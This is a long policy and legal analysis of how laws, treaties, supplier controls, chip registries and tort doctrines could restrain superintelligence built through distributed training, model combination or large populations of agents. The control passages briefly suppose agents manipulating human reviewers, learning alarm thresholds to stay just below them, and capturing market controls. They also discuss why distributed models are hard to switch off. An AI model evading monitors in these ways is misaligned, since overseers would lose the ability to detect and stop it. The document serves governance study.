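The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is addressed to states. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI development, and each government would have to enforce the restrictions on people in its own territory. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

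These limits apply to a training run as a whole. Covenant-72B used about 4.8×10^23 operations, so it would have needed approval no matter how many people supplied the chips. The planned Marin run of about 2.5×10^24 operations would be illegal even though its developers publish their work. Under these limits, a government doesn't have to decide whose compute counts, but it still has to decide whom to order to stop.

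The draft has less effect on the other two cases. An integrator can combine existing models without a new training run, although limits on research towards superintelligence might cover developing a better orchestrator. Operators who run existing weights aren't training anything. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current, safe AI applications, and inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. A population of 50,000 agents could therefore look like permitted use.

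The draft addresses jurisdiction more directly than a national ban can. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would likely gain a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. They therefore want the halt to apply in every country, which would also prevent the 1,000 owners from moving their run to a country where it was legal.

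The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it, but it doesn't say whom the prohibition would bind. This suits an open letter, whose signatories can agree on the aim without agreeing on the details. Anyone turning it into law would have to decide whether to bind the people who train models, those who combine them, or those who run them.

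### Collectives and modifiers under laws already passed

The EU's AI Act regulates advanced models but does not ban superintelligence. The coordinator of a joint training run would typically be the provider under the Act. The Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but Hu and Rong note that these exemptions presuppose an identifiable provider and don't address developers who use pseudonyms.

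The one-third test for modifiers works for one large modification but not for many smaller ones. If 27 modifiers in succession each added just under a third of the original compute, the final model would have used almost ten times as much compute as the original. None of the 27 would count as a provider unless the authorities added their contributions together.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later training applied to an existing model, so someone who modifies a very large model can be covered. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. A volunteer network could therefore train a model above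 the compute threshold without facing these duties. The revenue test spares small businesses, but revenue is a poor measure of danger when many people supply the compute.

The table shows the likely result in each case, assuming that the joint training run uses 10^25 operations.

| Text | Training case | Combination case | Population case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The pause applies, but it is unclear which participants broke it | Covers the integrator; may cover vendors if "easily modified" survives | Covers operators if the agents form one system, or if each agent has a banned characteristic |
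| S. 2938 | Too small to be covered | Covers vendors of models above 10^26; probably covers an integrator that produces a system from them | Covers the developer before release if the model is above 10^26; may cover operators as owners |
| UK bill | Covers developers if the model is superintelligent | Covers the integrator | Covers operators only if the agents form one system |
| Draft treaty | Governments must prevent the run | Limits vendors' training; research limits may affect the integrator | Limits the original training; mostly permits use of existing weights |
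| EU AI Act | Coordinator or consortium is the provider | Integrator is a provider of the combined system | Developer is the provider; most modifiers are not |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Too small to be covered | Cover vendors that meet the thresholds | Cover the developer if it meets the thresholds |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Names nobody | Names nobody | Names nobody |

### Who crossed the line?

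The training case creates an *aggregation problem*, in which many small and lawful contributions add up to something unlawful. Suppose each of the 1,000 owners contributes 10^22 operations, which takes one H100 about 117 days at full speed. Their total is:

1,000 × 10^22 = 10^25

This total is exactly enough to trigger the Sanders–Casar pause. Each owner supplied only a thousandth of it, and the draft treaty would not require approval for a separate run of 10^22 operations.

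A rule that covered only people whose contribution was necessary to reach the threshold would treat people differently for doing the same thing. If 1,000 equal contributions add up to exactly 10^25, the rule would cover all 1,000 contributors, because removing any one would leave the total at 9.99×10^24. If one more person contributed the same amount, the total would rise to 1.001×10^25 and the rule would cover none of the 1,001, because removing any one would still leave enough.

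Blaming whoever pushed the total past the threshold would be no better. In Covenant-72B, participants trained at the same time and pooled their updates in rounds, so a whole group would cross the threshold together. Even if people contributed one after another, the person who crossed it would have done no more than those who came before.

Another approach is to hold the *initiator* responsible. Both S. 2938 and SB 53 mention starting a training run. Holding the initiator responsible makes sense because it normally chooses the model's size and the amount of training, and so knows before anyone else how much compute the run will need. For Covenant-72B, the initiator was Covenant AI.

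The approach works less well when a run outgrows its plan. Someone might start a run of 10^24 operations and leave, and others might then extend it tenfold. Teutonic-I is a harder case because its contributors trained successive versions, so there was no single run to initiate. A rule for projects like this would have to count the total compute used across every version that led to the final model, and treat anyone who took over or extended the project as a new initiator.

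A *minimum share* would limit a ban to large contributors. A minimum of 1% of the threshold, or 10^23 operations, would exempt all 1,000 equal contributors, while a minimum of 0.1% would cover them all. The right figure would depend on how many people took part, which the lawmaker can't know in advance. Large contributors could also divide their computers among several accounts to stay below it. A minimum share is therefore better for deciding whom to investigate first than for deciding who broke the law.

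The ban could also cover *everyone who knew* that the run would cross the threshold and contributed anyway. This is fairer to someone who joined what looked like a small research project, and it doesn't depend on how many others took part. Its main weakness is that it gives contributors a reason not to ask how large the run will be. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the initiator to publish the planned total and a running count during training. Anyone who kept contributing after the count approached 10^25 would find it hard to plead ignorance.

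Combining the initiator rule with liability for knowing contributors seems the most workable. The initiator would have to get approval and keep the count, and contributors would be punishable only if they knew the run was over the limit or heading there. A regulator could still order unknowing contributors to stop, and they could be punished if they continued, because they would then know.

### What a criminal ban would have to prove

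American courts are more likely to require proof of what a defendant knew when a crime carries a long prison sentence. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a man could not be convicted of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle could fire automatically, though he didn't need to know that possessing it was illegal. The Court relied partly on the severity of the penalty, up to ten years in prison. The Sanders–Casar bill would allow up to 20 years, so courts would probably require similar knowledge unless Congress clearly said otherwise.

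The 10^25 pause would depend on the amount of compute, which an initiator can calculate before training and a contributor can read if someone publishes it. The permanent ban would depend on whether the system beats people in most domains or can disempower humanity, and people may not know that until after training. This uncertainty is one reason Scher and colleagues propose a low compute limit. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but people can know it before they act.

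A prosecutor might instead charge someone with attempting to build superintelligence. Attempt generally requires intent to bring about the forbidden result, which could be easier to prove against a company than against a network. Scher and colleagues point out that many AI companies openly aim to build systems that surpass people at all cognitive tasks. Someone who rents out a chip to a network for tokens may lack that intent and only want the money.

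American nuclear law offers a useful model for the training case. Sanders and Casar compare their prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and US law makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development" of an atomic weapon. Under an offence worded this way, prosecutors would have to show that the accused knew what the project was and helped it, but not identify who crossed the legal threshold. Lawmakers would still need to exclude people whose help was remote or routine, such as the electricity supplier.

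In the combination case, the integrator can test the whole system and would usually know what it can do. An integrator that refused to test might still be convicted, because American courts can treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. Vendors would be harder to convict. Each may know that its model is part of a larger system without knowing how capable that system is. Under the general American law on helping with a crime, a supplier must also intend to further the crime. A vendor that designed special features for the integrator's superintelligence would be much easier to convict than one that sold ordinary access.

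The U.S. Senate bill would avoid these difficulties because its daily fine doesn't depend on what the violator knew. This may be reasonable for a company that can hire lawyers and measure its own compute, but it is much harsher on a contributor who supplied one chip and could owe $1 million for each day of a violation.

Knowledge is hardest to prove in the population case. An operator knows what their own agent is supposed to do, but may have no way of seeing what all 50,000 agents do together. Authorities could inform operators by publicly warning that agents running on a certain model had jointly become superintelligent. Operators who saw the warning and kept their agents running could no longer say they didn't know. A prosecutor would still have to show that each operator had seen it.

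## Stopping a system that no single party can switch off

Convicting someone stops an AI system only if that person controls it. Otherwise, the conviction leaves an incapacitation gap. In the population case, imprisoning one operator would stop only that operator's agents. Governments faced such a gap with Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service whose software kept running after one of its founders went to prison. Its use still fell sharply because companies that people relied on to reach it stopped cooperating. A large AI system would depend on more suppliers than Tornado Cash did, and most proposals for stopping such a system rely on those suppliers.

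### Why a shared model is hard to switch off

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes this gap for models trained across a network. A few people can stop a company's model by cutting the power to its data centre, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, the owners would all have to withdraw within a short time, and those who earned money from it would be reluctant to. A model able to influence people might also attract new contributors to replace those who left, even if it weren't self-aware. Long works for Pluralis, which builds such networks, and still calls the difficulty of stopping them their most significant long-term risk.

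Suppose software divides a model into 50 pieces and gives each piece to 20 of the 1,000 owners. The network loses the model only when all 20 holders of some piece have left. If 700 owners chosen at random obeyed an order to leave, the chance of losing the model would be about 4%. If 900 left, it would be over 99%. But an authority that knew who held each piece would need to reach only the 20 holders of one piece, provided that they hadn't passed on copies, so knowing who holds what could matter more than getting most owners to obey.

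If most of Covenant-72B's participants had withdrawn, training would have stopped, but any of them could have kept running their own full copy of the model. Long wants future networks to make models *unextractable*, so that assembling a usable copy would take more compute than training the model from scratch. Shutting down such a network would shut down the model permanently, because no private copy would survive.

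Long also suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders who thought a run was dangerous could join it and keep contributing bad updates until training failed. This could work if the network checks only a sample of updates and makes contributors caught cheating forfeit a deposit, since a government could afford to lose the deposits. It would fail if the network could check every update with little computation. Better protection against sabotage would therefore make a dangerous run harder to stop, and the only option left might be to physically disrupt the communication lines. Bad updates also have no effect on a model that has already finished training.

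Kryś and colleagues are less worried about ordinary open-weight models. Running one at scale still takes specialised chips, which are usually in large data centres where an authority can intervene. That would change if strangers' machines could jointly run a model, as well as train it, without a coordinator, which developers are working to make possible.

### What happened to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit equal amounts into a shared pool and later withdraw them to new addresses. A mathematical proof shows that the person withdrawing made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The service consists of *smart contracts*, which are programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain and run by thousands of computers around the world. In 2020, its developers gave up the power to change or delete the main contracts.

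In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. Dutch police arrested one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, two days later. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He left prison under electronic monitoring in February 2025 to prepare an appeal.

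Six users challenged the sanctions in an American court. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Sanctions law let the Treasury block property, but the court held that the unchangeable contracts, which nobody could switch off, were not property because nobody could own them or prevent others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a month later a lower court barred it from enforcing them again.

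The ruling didn't protect the founders from prosecution. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

The contracts never stopped running, and Hu and Rong note that they were still processing transactions and accruing fees after Pertsev's sentence. But Hu and Rong also cite an analysis by Cristodaro and colleagues, which found that the sanctions had cut transaction volumes sharply because intermediaries complied. A report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached the same conclusion. GitHub removed the project's code, the company behind the digital currency USDC froze funds at the sanctioned addresses, and firms that connect many users to Ethereum blocked requests to the contracts.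 A determined user could still reach the contracts directly, but most people relied on those companies.

Hu and Rong conclude that the threat of prison had no effect on the protocol's operation. That is true of the code, but it understates what the authorities achieved. Fewer people used the protocol, and the prosecutions may have discouraged others from building something similar.

A sharp fall in use gives a government most of what it wants against money laundering, because every offence needs a user. It would be less reassuring for a superintelligence, since a single running copy might do great harm. However, a large model would be harder than Tornado Cash to keep running once suppliers withdrew, because it needs expensive chips, a lot of electricity and people to maintain the machines. Ethereum's participants ran Tornado Cash's contracts alongside everything else on the network for a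 small fee.

Acting through intermediaries can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Companies complied with the Tornado Cash sanctions almost at once, but the appeals court took more than two years to find the sanctions unlawful. In the meantime, people with legitimate reasons for privacy lost easy access to Tornado Cash.

### The suppliers a spread-out system still needs

The table sets out what a law could require of each kind of supplier.

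| Supplier | Possible duty | Cases it would affect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and owners | Register large clusters and report sales | Mainly training | Small clusters and chips already sold are hard to find |
| Cloud firms | Verify customers, report large jobs and suspend accounts when ordered | All three | Customers can go to another firm or country, or buy machines |
| Sites that host weights | Delay risky uploads and remove weights when ordered | Population, and training once someone publishes the model | People keep the copies they have downloaded |
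| Model vendors | Verify integrators and withdraw access when ordered | Combination | Each vendor sees only part of the system, and open-weight models can replace its own |
| Payment services | Refuse payments to banned runs or agents | Training and population, where participants expect payment | Volunteers need no payment, and some cryptocurrency transfers involve no company |
| Protocol maintainers | Add a way to pause the system and use it when ordered | Training and population | Participants can refuse the update or copy the old software |

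Cloud firms could act soonest, because they can already use billing records to see how many chips a customer used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based controls by how close they are to practical use, and rates this one as ready now. But each firm has records only of its own customers, and none of privately owned machines.

Software can also help firms recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests, though researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Even with 95% accuracy for both kinds of job, if one job in 100 was AI training, the software would wrongly flag about five jobs for each one it correctly identified.

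Another proposal would have each firm count a customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issue a warning when the total approached a legal threshold. This would work against one company renting many chips, but in the training case no single owner's account would come close to the threshold. To detect that case, firms would have to share their counts and know which customers were working together.

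Sites that host model weights have the most influence before they publish them. A host could delay publishing a very capable model until its developer had shown the results of safety tests. Removing the weights after release achieves much less, because other people already have copies. The developer might also publish the weights somewhere else.

Payments matter more in systems that rely on rewards, such as the Covenant-72B run and agents that pay for their own computing. Machine owners usually have to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money to pay their electricity bills, often through an exchange that a government can regulate. Cutting off payments would do little to stop people who contribute out of conviction or curiosity.

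Protocol maintainers may have more power than the word "decentralised" suggests. The reported rebuilding of Covenant AI's section of Bittensor is one example. But that power depends on participants accepting the maintainers' version of the protocol, because if enough of them preferred the old one, they could run it on a separate network.

Most of these businesses also serve many lawful customers. They can more easily obey a specific order, such as one to close a named account, than meet a general duty to discover whether customers are jointly building a superintelligence. But the authorities would have to find the system before they could issue such an order.

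### Registering and tracking chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on tracking chips to find prohibited training. Governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and require its owner to keep it at a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and governments would update it every 90 days. They would also have to announce transfers 14 days in advance and get approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

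Tracking would begin at the factory. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

The limit of 16 fits the treaty's limits on training. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to reach the maximum of 10^24. Few individuals own that many. A lower limit would cover more clusters but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think authorities could probably find sites with 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

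In the training case, the definition of a cluster would matter as much as its size. Chips in different places count together if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Under that wording, 17 strangers who each contributed one H100 to a joint run would form a cluster that needed registration, and they would have to move their chips to a declared site. Covenant-72B's participants would each have been over the limit on their own, since each needed at least eight B200 chips, which have about the same computing power as 18 H100s.

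The rule does much less in the population case. An operator running the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have enough chips to need registration, but the treaty would mostly let them continue. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't prevent people from using models that developers have already released, and would limit only further training of those models, to 10^23 operations. They concede that if someone had already trained a model that was catastrophically dangerous to run, governments would need more invasive measures to control running as well as training. A population of agents that became superintelligent on existing weights would create that situation.

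The limit would also have to fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. This is one reason they also want to restrict research into better algorithms.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that training spread over small sites weakens rules based on compute thresholds. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues, recommends four main countermeasures and rates, by judgment rather than testing, how well each would work against private groups and against governments.

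| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Registration based on memory as well as computing power | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

The memory rule would amend the draft treaty to require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory. Rahman also recommends ordinary financial investigation, since large chip purchases leave records. Rahman doesn't recommend limiting everyone's internet speed, because that would place an extreme burden on people who have nothing to do with AI.

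*Location checks* would show whether registered chips were where their owners said. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. Rahman notes that current chips lack this feature and that owners could add it only to those with suitable built-in software. Meters that count a chip's operations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely.

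Whistleblower programmes could start sooner because they need no new hardware. They suit spread-out operations because any of the many people needed to install and maintain the machines could report what was happening. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, which Rahman reports has passed the US Senate, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of unauthorised training. The draft treaty would grant asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancel any confidentiality agreement that forbade them to report. For unauthorised training, a fixed payment would probably work better than a share of the penalty, which might be worth little if the offenders were volunteers with few assets.

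The draft treaty also allows *challenge inspections*, which give a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. Each inspection needs the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty allows at most 20 inspections a year in each country, so inspecting 1,000 sites in one country would take 50 years, although the country's own police could search them much faster. Rahman recommends inspecting all the sites of a suspected network at the same time, because some training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

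### Controlled markets for agents

Chip rules have little effect on agents that run existing weights, but authorities could regulate how the agents deal with one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets that are separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure, with controlled channels between them. An agent would take part as follows:

1. Its owner proves their legal identity and registers the agent under an ID that nobody can forge. Any agents that it creates need the same link to a legal owner.
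2. The owner registers a role for it, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and information it can use.
3. Before it accepts a high-risk task, it puts down a deposit, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
4. The market records its actions in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
5. Monitoring software looks for sudden jumps in what groups of agents can do. If it finds one, a *circuit breaker* slows the agents involved or, in an emergency, pauses the whole market.

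A market that handled the agents' exchanges would let someone see what all 50,000 agents were doing together, which no single operator can do. It would also provide an off switch that doesn't depend on the operators. If the agents are superhuman only when they cooperate, pausing their exchanges removes that capability even while every agent keeps running. Without such a market, an authority would have to switch off a great many agents. If each agent dealt with ten others chosen at random, a large connected group would remain until about 90% of the agents had been switched off.

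Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. A market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and any channel that allows this could also let them cause harm. Agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people who review their work. They might also learn the alarm thresholds and stay just below them, so the market's operators would have to keep some thresholds secret. Powerful people or the agents themselves could capture the central controls and disable them or turn them against others.

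Getting people to join may be even harder. Companies that run agent marketplaces would have to build the controls, and operators would have to prefer those markets to the open internet. Moltbook grew quickly without requiring anything comparable. Safety checks also cost money, so agents that skip them could charge less. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more and insurers that refuse to cover unsafe ones. These incentives could work for businesses, which worry about liability, but hobbyists might ignore them. A law barring businesses from hiring unregistered agents could help by cutting those agents off from much of the paid work.

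### Rules built into protocols

Hu and Rong also want technical limits, but would put them in the protocols that agents use to identify themselves, trade and obtain computing power. These limits would be *constitutive* rules, the philosopher John Searle's term for rules that define what counts as a valid action, whereas ordinary laws are enforced by punishing people who disobey. If a protocol accepts payments only from registered agents, a payment from an unregistered agent fails, whether or not anyone knows who owns that agent.

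They give two draft Ethereum standards as early examples. ERC-8004 sets up public registries of agents' identities, reputations and verified work. ERC-8183 governs paid jobs. The client pays into a smart contract, which releases the money only after an evaluator approves the agent's work. An optional check can block funding for a job if the agent's reputation is too low. Tornado Cash had no comparable step at which anyone could withhold approval.

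Neither standard requires a human's name, whereas the markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose would tie every agent to a legal owner. The standards could limit a system that nobody can switch off, but a court would still have nobody to hold responsible. An evaluator also decides whether one agent did one job properly, and 50,000 acceptable jobs might still add up to something dangerous. To detect this, a protocol would need to monitor the whole group of agents, as a controlled market does.

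Since the people who write such rules have a good deal of power over everyone else, Hu and Rong set four ethical conditions:

- *Legitimacy*: the rule-makers need some form of democratic authority. Votes by token holders are a poor substitute, because the wealthy have more votes and people without tokens have none.
- *Contestability*: people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through upgrades or expiry dates.
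- *Transparency*: the rule-makers must explain in ordinary language what the rules do and what trade-offs they involve, as well as publishing the code.
- *Non-domination*: no designer, rich token holder or machine operator should be able to exercise arbitrary power over others.

Contestability makes a system easier to stop, because a government can order the people who can change its rules to add a pause or block a particular agent. In an unchangeable contract, nobody can even correct a mistake. A contestable protocol would have a much smaller incapacitation gap than Tornado Cash, though people who would misuse the power to change it could also gain that power.

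Those who would have to adopt these rules include blockchain communities, the programmers who maintain their software, certification bodies and the makers of chips with sealed areas. Hu and Rong argue that these groups are fewer and easier to identify than anonymous operators. But agents could move to a more permissive blockchain, and the rules would not affect anyone who never used a blockchain. The rules would work best if most owners of suitable machines refused jobs from unregistered agents, because leaving the protocol would then mean losing access to computing power. Both standards were still drafts and not widely used when Hu and Rong described them in May 2026.

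### Wide ownership as a safeguard

Some supporters of decentralised AI see the lack of an off switch as protection, because a switch gives power to whoever controls it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded the decentralised AI network SingularityNET, has long argued that no single company or government should control general AI.

Long gives several reasons shared ownership might reduce risk overall. If a few companies supply the AI tutors that most students use, they will influence how a generation sees the world. Shared ownership would give more people a say, including people in countries that can't afford to train their own frontier models. Developers who pool their computers would also have less reason to race one another and neglect safety. A public training process would let outsiders look for hidden flaws. And if the weights couldn't be extracted, nobody could privately remove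 the model's safeguards.

The training runs so far support only part of this. Covenant AI published its methods, but it made the main decisions itself. It also released the weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards. In the networks Long proposes, people would own the model in proportion to the compute they contributed, which favours those with the most chips. Long accepts this and notes that large data centres could also join. A company that supplied most of the compute might end up with most of the control.

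Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because they can adopt any method that works well for decentralised networks. That would limit how far such networks could counter concentrated power. The researchers see other benefits, such as letting people help train a model on private data they would not hand over to a company.

Wide ownership makes it harder for one owner to misuse a model, since the others can object, but it doesn't help much if the model itself behaves dangerously, because the owners then need to act quickly and together. They could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that a minority can pause the system. For example, any 100 of the 1,000 owners might be able to stop it, while restarting it would take 501. This would work only if no owner had a complete copy to run alone.

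Another objection is that enforcing these controls would require intrusive surveillance. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues that what people call AI is distributed computing, so regulating it as a whole means regulating computers, networks and data in general. The draft treaty's powers to track chips, monitor training and interview researchers could be abused.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that risk but think the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers and control by several countries.

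This reply is convincing for large data centres, which are few and already attract official attention. It is weaker for the population case, where enforcement could require authorities to know which programs people run at home. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible. They propose preventing anyone from training a model that would make such monitoring necessary.

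## Dividing liability among many contributors

A dangerous AI system may harm people before authorities stop it. If victims sue, a court would have to decide which contributors caused the harm and how much each should pay. American courts have five main doctrines for harm with several possible causes. They developed these in cases about polluted lakes, hunting accidents and prescription drugs. The doctrines would work fairly well in the combination case, where victims can sue a known integrator. In the training case, each of the 1,000 computer owners might owe almost nothing or the entire loss, depending on the doctrine. In the population case, victims may be unable to show that any particular operator contributed.

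### What a claimant must prove

In an American negligence case, the person suing (the claimant) has to show that each of five things is more likely than not:

1. *Duty*: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. *Breach*: the defendant was careless.
3. *Factual cause*: the carelessness contributed to the harm.
4. *Scope*: the harm was one of the risks that made the conduct careless.
5. *Damage*: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

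In the training case, claimants would first have difficulty proving breach, because lending a chip to what looks like a research project isn't obviously careless. A ban would help them, because in most American states breaking a safety law counts as negligence or as evidence of it. But courts usually excuse someone who had no reason to know the facts that made the law apply.

The scope of liability matters most to whoever publishes a model's weights. A publisher might argue that it shouldn't be liable for a stranger's crime, but that argument is weaker if publishing the weights was careless because such crimes were likely.

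Under *strict liability*, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. In product cases, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

### Why the "but for" test fails

Courts usually test factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Suppose 1,000 owners train a model in 90 days, and it later disables a hospital's computers. If any one owner had stayed out, the other 999 would have finished about two hours later, and the harm would still have happened. So no single owner's conduct meets the test, even though together they produced the model. The population case has the same problem, because an agent whose usual partner is missing can pass its task to another agent.

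Courts have long made an exception when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another before burning the claimant's property. Minnesota's highest court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial cause, even if the other fire would have done the same damage. This exception doesn't apply to the 1,000 owners, since none of them could have trained the model alone.

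The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a contribution is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. The UK Supreme Court used a similar idea in *FCA v Arch Insurance* (2021), where it imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. Each person belonged to some group that was just large enough, even though the others could have done it without them. By the same reasoning, if 900 of the 1,000 owners could have trained the model, all 1,000 are causes of the harm.

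The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, takes a similar approach but excludes trivial contributions. One owner's 0.1% contribution might well be trivial. But if a court excused every owner for that reason, the victims would get nothing from the group that supplied all the computers.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this difficulty in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a criminal case about compensation. Thousands of people had viewed images of one victim's abuse, and she sought nearly $3.4 million from a man who had possessed two of them. The Court rejected a strict "but for" test, under which no viewer would have owed her anything, but it refused to make one man pay for the harm all of them caused. It told lower courts to set an amount that reflected his relative role, but gave no exact formula.

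### Joint and several liability, and several liability

Under *joint and several liability*, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any liable party, who must then recover shares from the others. It traditionally applies when several wrongdoers cause one injury that nobody can divide. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), salt water from two companies' pipelines killed the fish in a man's lake. The companies had acted independently, and the owner couldn't show how much damage each had done. The Texas Supreme Court let him claim the full amount from either.

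Joint and several liability protects victims when one wrongdoer is missing or bankrupt, but can be harsh on a minor contributor. In *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), a jury found Disney 1% responsible for a collision on a ride, the claimant's fiancé 85% and the claimant 14%. Florida's highest court held Disney liable for 86% of the loss. Florida has since abolished the rule for most negligence claims.

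Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share of the loss, so the court must determine each share. In *McIntyre v. Balentine* (1992), Tennessee's highest court told juries to assign fault by percentage and declared joint and several liability obsolete. Other states combine the two rules. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it was more than 50% responsible.

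### Acting in concert

People who carry out a wrongful plan together can each be liable for all the harm it causes, and so can someone who knowingly gives them substantial help. This avoids the "but for" problem, because the claimant doesn't have to show that the plan would have failed without a particular helper.

In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a woman liable for a homeowner's death after her partner killed him during a burglary. The partner made his living by selling what he stole, and she kept his accounts. She took no part in the burglary, but the court found her liable because she knew she was helping an illegal business and violence was a foreseeable result.

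Providing an ordinary service usually does not make a company liable for aiding a customer's wrongdoing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to keep the Islamic State's supporters off their platforms, because the companies had given the group no special treatment. A vendor that sells an integrator ordinary access to its model would probably escape liability for the same reason, as would a storage firm like the one that carried Covenant-72B's updates. An initiator who plans a banned training run probably would not escape liability, nor would contributors who knew about the plan and gave substantial help.

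The population case fits this doctrine poorly, because 50,000 strangers who start similar programs haven't agreed on anything. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a competition case, hotel guests alleged that several Las Vegas hotels had kept prices high by using the same pricing software. A federal court dismissed the claim in 2024, partly because the hotels were free to reject the software's recommendations, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025. Competition law has its own rules, but operators who independently choose the same model would have a similar defence.

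### When nobody knows who caused the harm

*Alternative liability* comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man at about the same time, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't show whose gun it came from. California's highest court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. The doctrine applies only if every defendant acted wrongfully and the claimant cannot reasonably identify which one caused the harm. Courts also usually require the claimant to sue everyone who might have caused it.

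That could help if records narrowed the source of an attack to three carelessly run agents, but not if the culprit might be any of 50,000 operators, most of whom did nothing wrong. It also doesn't fit the training case, where there is no single culprit because every accepted contribution affected the weights.

*Market-share liability* covers larger groups. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage that was later found to cause cancer in some users' daughters. About 200 companies had made it, and the claimant couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The same California court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills. The court clarified in 1988 that each company owed only its own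 share, so if the companies in court held 70% of the market, a claimant would receive 70% of her loss.

If an untraceable agent caused harm, a court might use download figures in place of sales to divide the loss among developers of open-weight models. But market-share liability depends on the products carrying nearly the same risk. New York's highest court refused to extend it to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), because guns differ and their makers didn't all market them in the same way. Agents with the same weights differ too, because their operators choose the harnesses. Even if a court split a $100 million loss equally among 50,000 operators, each would owe $2,000, which might not cover the cost of suing that operator.

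The table shows how the five doctrines fit the three cases.

| Doctrine | Training case | Combination case | Population case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | One liable contributor could owe everything | Works well, since a few firms can agree in advance how to share losses | One liable operator could owe everything |
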